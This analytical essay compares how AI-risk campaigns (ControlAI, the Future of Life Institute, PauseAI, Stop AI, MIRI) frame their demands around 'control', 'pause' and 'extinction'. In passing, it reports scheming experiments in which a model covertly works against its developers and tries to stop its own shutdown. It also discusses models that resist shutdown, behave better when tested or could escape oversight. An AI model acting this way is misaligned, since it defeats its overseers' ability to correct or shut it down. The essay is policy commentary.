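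By September 2026 the campaigners were asking for faster and more specific measures. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination on the institute's behalf, but thought the urgency of the situation called for practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A regulator could impose these limits without first defining superintelligence.

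If nobody can ever control a superintelligence, the conditional ban becomes permanent. Some signatories would be content with that. Fry believes that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control, in which case no research could meet the condition. Yuval Noah Harari and Moore call superintelligence completely unnecessary. But Bengio discusses how to advance towards it safely, and Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although Tegmark says in the same press release that experts want to ban superintelligence.

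A supporter can reply that a permanent ban would be right if control were impossible, and anyone who agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster should accept this. But the reply does not address the possibility that control is achievable and scientists take 30 years longer than necessary to agree that it is, while people die of diseases a superintelligence could have cured. How much that delay matters depends on how much of the benefit ordinary, specialised AI can deliver, and the institute's supporters think it can deliver most of it.

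Ball also objected that a ban would need worldwide enforcement. If some countries stayed out, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. If every country joined, the body that policed them might have almost unchecked power, which he considered worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), critics in Silicon Valley and the White House also accuse the institute of spreading doom and handing the lead to China.

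Alexander questioned whether enforcement would have to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Another participant, whom Mowshowitz calls Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating an all-powerful authority. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who signed the statement, argued that neither the United States nor China would win by building something it could not control. He also recalled that Xi Jinping had asked for an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command. That agreement is encouraging, but neither country gave up a commercial lead by making it, and a ban on superintelligence would also need inspectors. *A Narrow Path* accepts that governments would have to monitor training runs, which would be bearable if only a few enormous data centres could do the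 training but much more intrusive if small companies could do it too.

Finally, scientists may be unable to show that a superintelligence is safe without building one. Ball could not see how existing research would continue under the ban. Simeon thought that developers could prove safety in advance. Mowshowitz doubted that proof was possible for a superintelligence and thought the realistic aim was reducing the risk to an acceptable level. ControlAI's 2023 plan avoided this problem by exempting an international laboratory, but the statement has no exemption. Researchers would have to test their methods on weaker systems and then persuade their colleagues that the methods would still work on a superintelligence. Nobody in the exchange explained how they could do that.

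### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The clause reappeared in 2026 in a much longer document. The institute had helped write AI principles before, at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, where leading industry figures took part and the resulting principles were optimistic. This time it kept the companies out. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's programme on possible futures, told Nguyen (2026) in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that this was deliberate, because corporate interests tended to take over such meetings.

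Tegmark invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in early January 2026, after smaller workshops that included one in Manhattan. Church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and Trump supporters went through the draft together, and at least 94% of those present approved each position. People who accept an invitation from the institute probably worry about AI already, which makes the figure less surprising, but the agreement between left and right is still unusual.

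The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March, although its list of open letters gives the date as 24 March. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings, though Dawn reported 34. The supporting organisations named in the launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The declaration's website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations.

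The institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had signed. According to Nguyen's corrected report, the supporter was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute added a statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles and affirming the five headings. It also wants work to be central to AI policy and rejects the idea that companies' adoption of AI is inevitable.

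The declaration's first heading is "Keeping Humans in Charge", and the first principle under it is that human control is "non-negotiable". The prohibition on superintelligence comes third, with two small changes from the 2025 statement. The statement required a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely and controllably, while the declaration requires scientists to agree only that it *can* be. The declaration also prohibits superintelligence "until" the conditions hold, where the statement said "not lifted before", which suggests that the ban ends once they do. The drafters may have meant nothing by this. On a literal reading, though, a company could satisfy the scientific condition by publishing a convincing method, even if nobody trusted the company to use it.

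Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had not signed the 2025 statement, but he is one of the first four signatories listed on the declaration's website. The softer clause may have made signing easier, or he may have liked the other 32 principles. By signing, he publicly supported a conditional prohibition.

### What the declaration adds to control

The other principles under the first heading supply much of what the 2025 statement lacks. Under these principles, people should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems, and operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. If it is not obvious that people can control a highly autonomous system, an independent body with the power to forbid it should review it before development starts. That body could also judge whether the "controllably" condition is met, at least for one system at a time.

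These rules can apply to existing systems, so a regulator could begin work without waiting for superintelligence. They bar developers from designing AI to resist shutdown, replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or control weapons of mass destruction. But a model could learn to resist shutdown during training without being designed to, and the company could argue that it had followed the rules as written. An off-switch is also least reliable on the most capable systems, if Druzin and colleagues are right that a superintelligence might disable it.

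The declaration's remaining headings cover monopolies, chatbots that encourage children to become attached to them, personal data, legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for executives. Control in the technical sense would solve few of these problems. The complaint about chatbots that manipulate children is that companies don't switch them off, although they can. An employer who replaces staff with software that works as instructed is fully in control of it. Here the signatories want control over companies, as ControlAI did when it campaigned against deepfakes.

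The wider meaning brought in allies who would probably not have joined a campaign about superintelligence alone. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers on its own about child safety but would get further alongside other unions, religious groups and some political opponents. The institute backed the campaign with up to $8 million of advertising in five states.

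Some of the declaration's principles are also in tension. It opposes concentrated power, yet the prohibition it carried over may need a strong international enforcer, as Ball complained. It demands democratic support for major decisions about AI but calls human control non-negotiable, so it is unclear what should happen if voters prefer to hand some decisions to machines. The declaration lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", but this helps only if they can take those decisions back later.

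### What did the "millions" sign?

Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (16 September 2026), which features Aguirre, presumably refers to this movement. The declaration's website lists fewer than a thousand individual names. The millions in the title might be people who signed public petitions, or perhaps members of the supporting organisations, most of whom have signed nothing themselves.

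The main public petition, Ekō's "Stop the Race to Replace Humans", has a target of one million signatures. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) is one version of it. The button reads "Sign The Declaration", but the pledge is a separate, short text. Signers support a future in which AI serves people instead of replacing them. They ask governments and companies to protect dignity, creativity, work and relationships, to hold AI companies accountable and to invest in useful technology. The pledge mentions neither control nor superintelligence. In another version, Ekō prints the principles on human control, including the prohibition, above the same pledge, so some signers will have seen them.

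Ekō does use control to persuade people to sign. It tells visitors that every powerful technology in history has had an off-switch, which isn't true of a nuclear missile in flight. It also claims that companies are building systems "explicitly designed to resist being stopped", but names none.

A smaller petition, *Protect People, Not Big Tech's Profits*, appeared on Change.org on 25 August 2026. Its first demand is that people control how technology companies use their data, and its supporters endorse only the declaration's five headings, not the principles under them. The Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement in 2023 did not mention control, has begun a campaign to "keep humans in control of AI" with YouTube creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers. Signers of Team Human's *#TeamHuman* ask for a global slowdown through international agreements. Someone could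 sign all three petitions in support of human control without endorsing a ban on superintelligence.

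## What do pause groups and extinction campaigners say instead?

PauseAI and Stop AI put their demands in their names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, leads with what it expects to happen if companies succeed in building superintelligence. Its leaders called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All three groups share ControlAI's fear of superintelligence and use the word "control" somewhere, but not as their main message.

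### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and took the idea for its name from the pause letter of that March. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, PauseAI's largest single funder is now the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for "safely and controllably" rather than "pause". Meindertsma started from a fear of extinction. He told Meaker (2023), in the WIRED profile *Safety First*, that he cried every other day because any goodbye to his parents or friends could be the last.

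PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023, calling for a summit on AI risk and a pause "until we are sufficiently prepared" (PauseAI, 2023). By October 2024 the group had expanded its proposal, arguing that nobody should train a system that exceeds GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems "safely and keep them under democratic control" (PauseAI, 2024).

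Control in that sentence is political. PauseAI uses "democratic control" to say who should be in charge of the machine and "safely" to describe how it behaves, whereas the Future of Life Institute's "controllably" describes the machine. Even safe, controllable AI would have to wait for democratic control, because a superintelligence is "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". Democratic control requires more than the institute's "strong public buy-in". Residents who vote for a nuclear power station support it, but they control it only if they can also replace the people who run it.

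PauseAI also proposes an agency to decide whether AI is safe enough to build, which the Statement on Superintelligence lacks. Every UN member would sign a treaty creating the agency, which would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and companies would need its approval for each large training run and each release. It could approve training beyond GPT-4 only if safety "can be guaranteed", which is stricter than knowing how to build a system safely. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would ban such training permanently.

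PauseAI set its threshold far below superintelligence. It counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used over 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The leading companies' models passed GPT-4 long ago, so this demand would stop work that the Statement on Superintelligence allows. In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from the headline demand and asked for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", but kept the same condition for ending the pause.

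PauseAI's British branch defends the name in its review *One year of PauseAI UK*. It welcomes people who worry about lost jobs or killer robots, and hopes these worries will lead them to confront extinction. A campaign that recruits this way has reasons to weaken its demands, and the branch thinks that having the demand in its name makes this harder. This is a reasonable argument, because ControlAI could use its motto against both deepfakes and superintelligence, whereas anyone joining PauseAI can see from the name that it wants a pause, though not how long the pause would last.

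In this branch, after the pause and once researchers have solved alignment, the international agency would control any superhuman AI before its release and could use it to enforce the treaty. That is close to the almost unchecked authority that Dean Ball feared. As a safeguard, any sufficiently large group of countries could veto a release.

PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is separate from PauseAI, but PauseAI's *About Us* page includes it in a network that wants to pause frontier AI "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control". Elmore favours lawful pressure, and in April 2026 she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. In a 2024 documentary she holds up the message "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which is blunter than her organisation's name.

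### Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out of PauseAI because they wanted illegal protests. Stop AI removed both men in 2025 but kept their tactics, which UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares with those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

Stop AI wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently and to make companies destroy existing general-purpose models, meaning any as capable as GPT-4. It offers no condition for lifting the ban because, it argues, no experiment could show that an artificial general intelligence will never want something that leads to human extinction.

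Stop AI's proposal treats control as impossible. It calls for a new US agency whose members must believe that nobody can solve the "AI Control Problem", so that they never relax the ban. Such an agency could not weigh new evidence fairly, because a member who came to think the problem was solvable would no longer qualify. The demand for proof is also extreme, since no experiment can show even that a bridge will stand forever. Stop AI can reply that AI requires stronger proof than a bridge because its failure could kill everyone.

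One of Stop AI's proposed limits would ban much more than general intelligence. The group would first cap training at 10²⁵ operations, then lower the cap to 10¹², which it compares with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This confuses total operations with operations per second. By Stop AI's own figure, Watson could do 80 times 10¹² operations every second. The lower cap would outlaw almost every neural network in use, and Stop AI accepts that infrastructure might collapse as a result.

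In October 2024 Stop AI members set out to block OpenAI's entrances and be arrested. An organiser explains in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that they planned to plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Police arrested three people at another protest there in early 2025, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Stop AI hopes eventually to draw 3.5% of the population (about 12 million people in the United States) into peaceful protest. The figure comes from research on overthrowing governments and may not apply to banning a technology.

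### What the protesters carried

PauseAI's early protests were small but took place in several countries. Its organisers announced demonstrations in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023, in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Others followed at Bletchley Park that November, at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024 and in thirteen countries in May 2024. One participant told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that two people attended the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. A London protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

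On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on the harms AI already causes. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. The crowd chanted "Stop the slop!", and one woman wore a billboard on her head that read "WHO WILL BE WHOSE TOOL?", according to Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026). Other signs read "Pause before there's cause" and "EXTINCTION=BAD", according to AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest*.

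The marchers' formal demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) gave loss of control and extinction as reasons for the demand. It cited Stuart Russell, who said that the world was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50%.

Many marchers had other reasons. Transformer's reporter kept hearing about data centres and water, and met an illustrator who had spent six hours making a flag with the words "AI is the thief of everything". Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had all concluded "slow down". The attendee who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* was less happy, feeling the march had mostly been about bad technology billionaires and hoping journalists would report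 it as a march about extinction. A shared demand can bring these people together, but they may not agree on when the pause should end, because proof that the next model is safe would not help an illustrator whose work a company has copied.

Extinction became a prominent theme in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone and another Anthropic researcher put the risk above 10% within a decade. PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street on 15 September, and press coverage included IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had joined the campaign within days. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Joseph Miller, the branch's director. PauseAI had been giving that message for three years, so it probably clicked because others were now giving it too. Miller spoke of both extinction and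 control. He called 10% somewhat optimistic without a pause, but said that with one "we can get things under control".

American organisers used the verbs "stop" and "freeze". Protesters gathered outside the Dreamforce technology conference on 17 September under the slogan "Stop the AI Race" (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* used the slogan "Freeze AI Now!" for a walkout on 20 October and argued that the people, not technology bosses, should determine AI's future. That argument expresses the political meaning of control without using the word, although one partner organisation is called Humans in Control.

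About 1,000 people joined PauseAI UK's march from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November. One marcher complained that models were getting out of control and wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence, like the one on ozone-damaging chemicals, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Attendance had more than tripled in nine months, a little faster than the branch's estimate of a doubling every seven months. London often sees far bigger crowds.

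Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people along the same route with placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us" (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The plainest control slogan is the title of Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI*, but the group wants regulation and democratic oversight of the technology companies rather than a ban on superintelligence.

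### Why MIRI says that everyone dies

MIRI was known for technical research on alignment. In January 2024, its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. That year MIRI summed up its objective as "Shut it Down". It wants to convince the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide, and believes that nothing less will prevent AI from destroying humanity.

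Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had objected to softer wording from the start. In TIME in March 2023, he wrote that he had not signed the pause letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. He thought the danger would come from machines smarter than humans, rather than the human-competitive machines described in the letter, and that a laboratory might build one without noticing.

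In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue partly from a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, but the desires they evolved only roughly matched that result, and their descendants invented contraception. Companies likewise train AI to behave helpfully, but may produce a machine with other goals. If it were much more capable than people, it could pursue those goals at their expense. A critic can answer that developers test and retrain their models, which evolution could not do, but this helps only if the tests reveal the models' goals.

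Soares defends plain speaking in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wants people to say what they believe about the danger loudly and often, perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. He argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone encourages listeners to treat the belief as shameful. He also thinks people sound evasive when they talk about dangers other than the one they fear most, much as a patient can often tell when a doctor suspects cancer but talks only about diet. He suspects that many campaigners mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly.

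This advice best suits people as certain as Soares. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10% would mislead an MP by saying that everyone will die. By Soares's own standard, that campaigner should say 10%. A speaker who treats the danger as obvious may also lose listeners who don't find it obvious and want to hear the argument.

MIRI's explanation of the danger is close to ControlAI's. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected extinction to "result from loss of control to smarter-than-human AI systems". But MIRI leads with extinction, while ControlAI leads with loss of control. They differ more in how certain they sound. A person who thinks extinction unlikely can accept ControlAI's statement that building superintelligence "would risk our extinction", but not MIRI's book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

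The title also sounds more final than MIRI's demand. MIRI researchers have drafted an agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to limit training runs, track AI chips and stop dangerous research until development can proceed without these risks. People could keep using current, safe applications, so the agreement would allow models that Stop AI wants to destroy.

Some critics think talk of extinction is itself dangerous. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers even without calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano,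 who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. A single case can't show whether the rhetoric played a part. If Weiss-Blatt is right, her criticism also applies to ControlAI, which warns of extinction too.

### Words, demands and audiences

Groups that use different words mostly make similar demands. ControlAI emphasises control and MIRI emphasises extinction, but both want governments to halt the race to superintelligence until people can build it safely. PauseAI's demand covers weaker systems, but its condition for lifting the pause resembles the Future of Life Institute's. Only Stop AI wants a permanent ban, because it thinks control is impossible. Pull the Plug also favours the word "control", but its demand differs from ControlAI's.

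The audience explains each group's choice of words a little better. PauseAI needs a word that fits on a placard and tells marchers what to ask for, while MIRI can use a whole book to defend an alarming title. This explanation fits ControlAI only loosely. The group has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries, but it talks to lawmakers about extinction and uses "control" mostly with its supporters.

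| Group | Leading word | Demand | Condition for lifting it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Control | Prohibition of superintelligence | In *A Narrow Path*, at least 20 years and AI that people can control; none in the Canadian statement | Lawmakers |
| Future of Life Institute | Control, with safety | Prohibition of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | Public figures and the general public |
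| PauseAI | Pause | Pause in training the most powerful general AI | Knowledge of how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control | Volunteers and protesters |
| PauseAI US | Pause | Pause in frontier AI development | Proof of safety, and democratic control | Congress and the American public |
| Stop AI | Stop | Permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | None | The public, through civil disobedience |
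| MIRI | Extinction | Worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development | Development can proceed without the risks | Governments and general readers |

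## Why did campaigners choose control?

Leticia García Martínez, a lobbyist for ControlAI, has written the fullest account of how campaigners choose their words. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes what she told British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and how they reacted. A sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026.

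She gives reasons for speaking plainly, citing authorities and comparing AI with other dangerous industries. She does not say that ControlAI preferred "control" to "extinction", or explain the organisation's name. Her reasons are documented as advice on talking to lawmakers, but the claim that they led anyone to choose the word "control" is mostly inference.

Her evidence also comes only from her own experience as a lobbyist. She warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she judges a briefing by what they do afterwards, such as supporting the campaign or introducing her to a colleague.

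### Words that need no glossary

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so there is rarely anyone to research AI. She lists "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" as terms likely to confuse, and advises explaining the idea in plain language instead.

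"Loss of control" passes this test, since everyone knows what it means for a driver to lose control of a car, though she doesn't draw that conclusion herself. ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, come closer to it in their 2026 funding plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They report that most people find it intuitive that nobody could control an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that nobody should therefore build one. This is their impression from their own conversations, many with people who had agreed to a meeting.

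A drawback of a familiar word like "control" is that listeners already have their own idea of who has it. One parliamentarian assured ControlAI's staff that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Plain language doesn't overcome disbelief either. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Someone who thinks that will probably find loss of control as far-fetched as extinction.

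ControlAI does use some technical terms. Miotti and colleagues want decision-makers to understand "recursive self-improvement" and "compute" (computing power), and the British campaign statement uses "superintelligent".

### Who has to prove it?

If a lobbyist says that AI could cause human extinction, the listener will probably ask how, and the lobbyist then has to prove it. García Martínez admits that she lacks the authority to do this convincingly on her own, so she begins with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. The parliamentarian sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is on it. García Martínez then asks why these people are worried, which lets her explain how companies develop AI.

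She also cites authorities on loss of control, including the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety, and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle told the 2025 Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that people must avoid it at all costs.

So she met the burden of proof by quoting experts, and she did not need to drop "extinction" to do that. She doesn't make the argument herself, but her examples suggest that if control has an advantage here, it is that the people campaigners can quote on it are better suited to parliament. Some lawmakers suspect that the company heads who warn of extinction are advertising their products. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were willing to give up millions of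 dollars in shares. She doesn't need to defend Kyle this way, because he had no AI to sell, and Labour MPs take little risk by repeating a minister from their own party.

Quoting Kyle does not show that loss of control is likely. He said how bad it would be, and the experts behind the international report disagree about how likely it is.

Loss of control is also easier to illustrate than extinction, because nobody can stage even a small version of extinction. García Martínez finds examples especially helpful on this subject and recommends Apollo Research's 2024 experiments on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. *The Times* covered the research under a headline about ChatGPT trying to stop its own shutdown. She often refers to that article in briefings, and parliamentarians usually ask to keep the press cuttings she brings. Such experiments can show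 a model resisting control, but they fall short of full loss of control because the researchers can still switch the model off.

### An argument to take home

A lawmaker who supports a campaign has to defend it to constituents and colleagues. García Martínez points out that lawmakers can't just say nice people made a compelling pitch, so she wants arguments short enough to remember.

One of her examples is "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI systems learn from data, and even their developers understand little of what goes on inside them. She quotes Dario Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work. Her other example is that companies are now developing not only tools but also agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction.

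Together, the two lines explain why people might lose control of AI, though neither uses the word "control". If an MP tells constituents only that AI could kill everyone, they will ask how, the same question the lobbyist faces. Saying that companies are building agents they neither understand nor know how to control answers part of that question. This is probably the best reason for talking about control. It treats loss of control as the explanation for the extinction risk, so a campaigner who accepts it would use both "control" and "extinction".

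In her sequel García Martínez adds the rule "Don't make arguments others can't repeat", which is about honesty, although it sounds like the same advice. A lobbyist who tells Labour one thing and the Conservatives another will lose the trust of both once they find out. "Extinction" satisfies this rule as well as "control" does, provided the lobbyist says it to everyone. The rule would count against a campaigner who spoke of control in public and extinction only in private.

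### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

García Martínez tells lawmakers that other dangerous industries must demonstrate safety before they go ahead, and asks why AI should be different. She draws on the principle in *A Narrow Path* that high-risk engineering must be predictable and controllable, and sets her argument out formally:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
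3. Therefore, AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

Her examples are bridges, which must withstand several times their maximum expected load; drugs, which go through several phases of trials; and aircraft, which regulators certify before they carry passengers. She uses them sparingly because a lawmaker may spend the rest of a short meeting talking about bridges instead of AI.

The second premise accurately describes what regulators do, but it doesn't show that their standards are justified, which the argument also requires. García Martínez seems to recognise this, since she says that an opponent could call the standards excessive. Critics of drug regulation, for example, argue that slow approvals cause deaths. But few people would fly in an uncertified airliner, so it is hard to reject all such standards.

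The examples of bridges, drugs and aircraft support proof of safety better than they support control. Only the aircraft has someone steering it, and a doctor can't take back a pill once a patient has swallowed it. ControlAI could reply that officials can close a bridge or withdraw a drug from sale. That is control over how people use a product, which a government could exercise over AI without knowing how to make a superintelligence obey.

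The first premise is more doubtful. Much AI resembles ordinary software, which companies release with faults and repair later, so the comparison works only for systems whose failure could badly harm people who never agreed to the risk. Even for those systems, there is no agreed measure of the strain on a superintelligence, while an engineer knows roughly what weight a bridge will carry. A scheming model might also behave better when it is being tested, which a bridge can't do. These differences weaken the analogy, but they hardly help ControlAI's opponents, because a machine that is harder to test than a bridge calls for more caution.

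Even if both premises hold, they do not justify a ban on development. A drug company may develop a new drug and try it on volunteers before approval, and a manufacturer may build and fly a prototype aircraft. By the same rules, a company could build a superintelligence and then ask for permission to sell it. To rule this out, ControlAI has to add that a superintelligence could escape or do irreversible harm during testing. The analogy therefore supports the binding regulation in ControlAI's British statement, but the case for a prohibition depends on the argument about loss of control.

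### Controllable tools

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, uses controllability to separate the AI he wants from the AI he would ban. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls the acceptable kind "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use, rather than AI that rivals or replaces them. Tools can still be dangerous, but he distinguishes a chainsaw from a pet tiger because only the tiger might decide to maim its owner.

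Aguirre has two requirements for human control. People must stay closely involved and make the important decisions themselves, and to the extent that a system acts on its own, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as other safety-critical industries provide. This specifies what an AI company would have to show a regulator, which ControlAI's analogy leaves out.

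The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof, an idea Aguirre credits to Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others. Programmers would prove, for example, that a person can always shut a program down. When Aguirre wrote, such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to make longer ones feasible. Such a proof still might not cover everything that matters, because a program with a provably working off-switch could persuade its operator not to use it.

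Aguirre defines control because his policy depends on it, and he doesn't claim to have chosen the word for its effect on audiences. The word still has political advantages. He argues that Tool AI could give people almost everything they want from the technology, so the institute can say what companies should build as well as what they shouldn't, which a warning of extinction doesn't do.

The word "control" also helps campaigners answer those who say that America must beat China to superintelligence. Aguirre describes that contest as a race to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". An official who doubts that AI will kill everyone may still see no point in racing to build a weapon that nobody can control.

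Control can also cover products that nobody considers an existential threat. In a later Future of Life Institute interview, *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre discusses how companies compete for people's attention and emotional attachment, as well as the race to superintelligence. He recommends purpose-built tools under "meaningful human control" as an alternative.

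### Why not alignment?

Researchers came to speak of "alignment" partly because a machine might act for people's good without being under their control. Campaigners went back to the older word, "control". García Martínez comes closest to explaining why when she warns that bringing up "unaligned superintelligence" can seem abrupt to a listener who lacks the background. But she says the same about AI escaping containment, so her warning is a reason to explain the background first rather than to avoid the word "alignment" in particular.

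In *Control Inversion*, an essay arguing that superintelligence would take power away from its makers, Aguirre calls alignment an "imprecisely-defined term" that people often confuse with control. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Lawmakers could turn the last two into rules, and inspectors could test them on existing systems. Understanding is hardly more precise than alignment, because nobody has settled how much is enough.

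He also argues that perfect alignment would not keep people in control of a superintelligence. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that the staff do ten weeks of work in one of the executive's working days. Even loyal staff would have to make most decisions without asking. Someone who cares only about good results might accept this arrangement, but someone who wants humans to keep making the decisions can't, and the word "alignment" doesn't express that demand.

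The choice of "control" may also have been political. Alignment is the name of a technical problem that AI companies employ teams to work on, so the word may suggest that they can solve the problem while they continue building. Anyone campaigning for a halt would have good reason to avoid that impression. This is an inference, since García Martínez doesn't mention it and Aguirre objects to the term on other grounds.

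Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, makes a related complaint in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. He thinks that people in AI safety, many of them close to the companies, keep finding clever projects that let them avoid telling the public and lawmakers about extinction. But his complaint would apply equally to a campaigner who talked only about control, since that campaigner would not be mentioning extinction either.

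"Control" also has this problem to some extent, because a company can promise better controls as easily as better alignment and keep building in the meantime. The word supports a halt only when paired with a rule that the company must first prove control, and a rule requiring proof of alignment would work in much the same way.

### The word that nobody was supposed to sign

When ControlAI first showed its British statement to some staffers and MPs, they all warned, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez found this discouraging and sometimes believed they were right. ControlAI kept the word anyway, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

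She kept it because leading experts describe the risk that way and she didn't want to change their message. She also learned from the experience to weigh feedback by how many people give it and how much the point matters. She will drop a minor point after a few objections, but wants far more evidence before dropping a central one.

ControlAI kept using the word "extinction" after politicians warned that it would put their colleagues off. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation of control wording, which is that campaigners found "extinction" put politicians off and replaced it with something gentler. Alfour recalls similar advice from policy experts, who said that extinction lay too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, and recommended talking about current issues instead. In his experience, persuading lawmakers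 to care was the easiest step, and the hard part was getting their attention.

Some readers of Alfour's post were unimpressed. One pointed out that only 35 of the 112 supporters at the time sat in the 650-seat House of Commons, and that 33 MPs had just signed a motion about chatbots. Another thought that signing a vague statement was little evidence that lawmakers would pass a law that cost companies money. Alfour replied that the experts had said it couldn't be done and that they were wrong.

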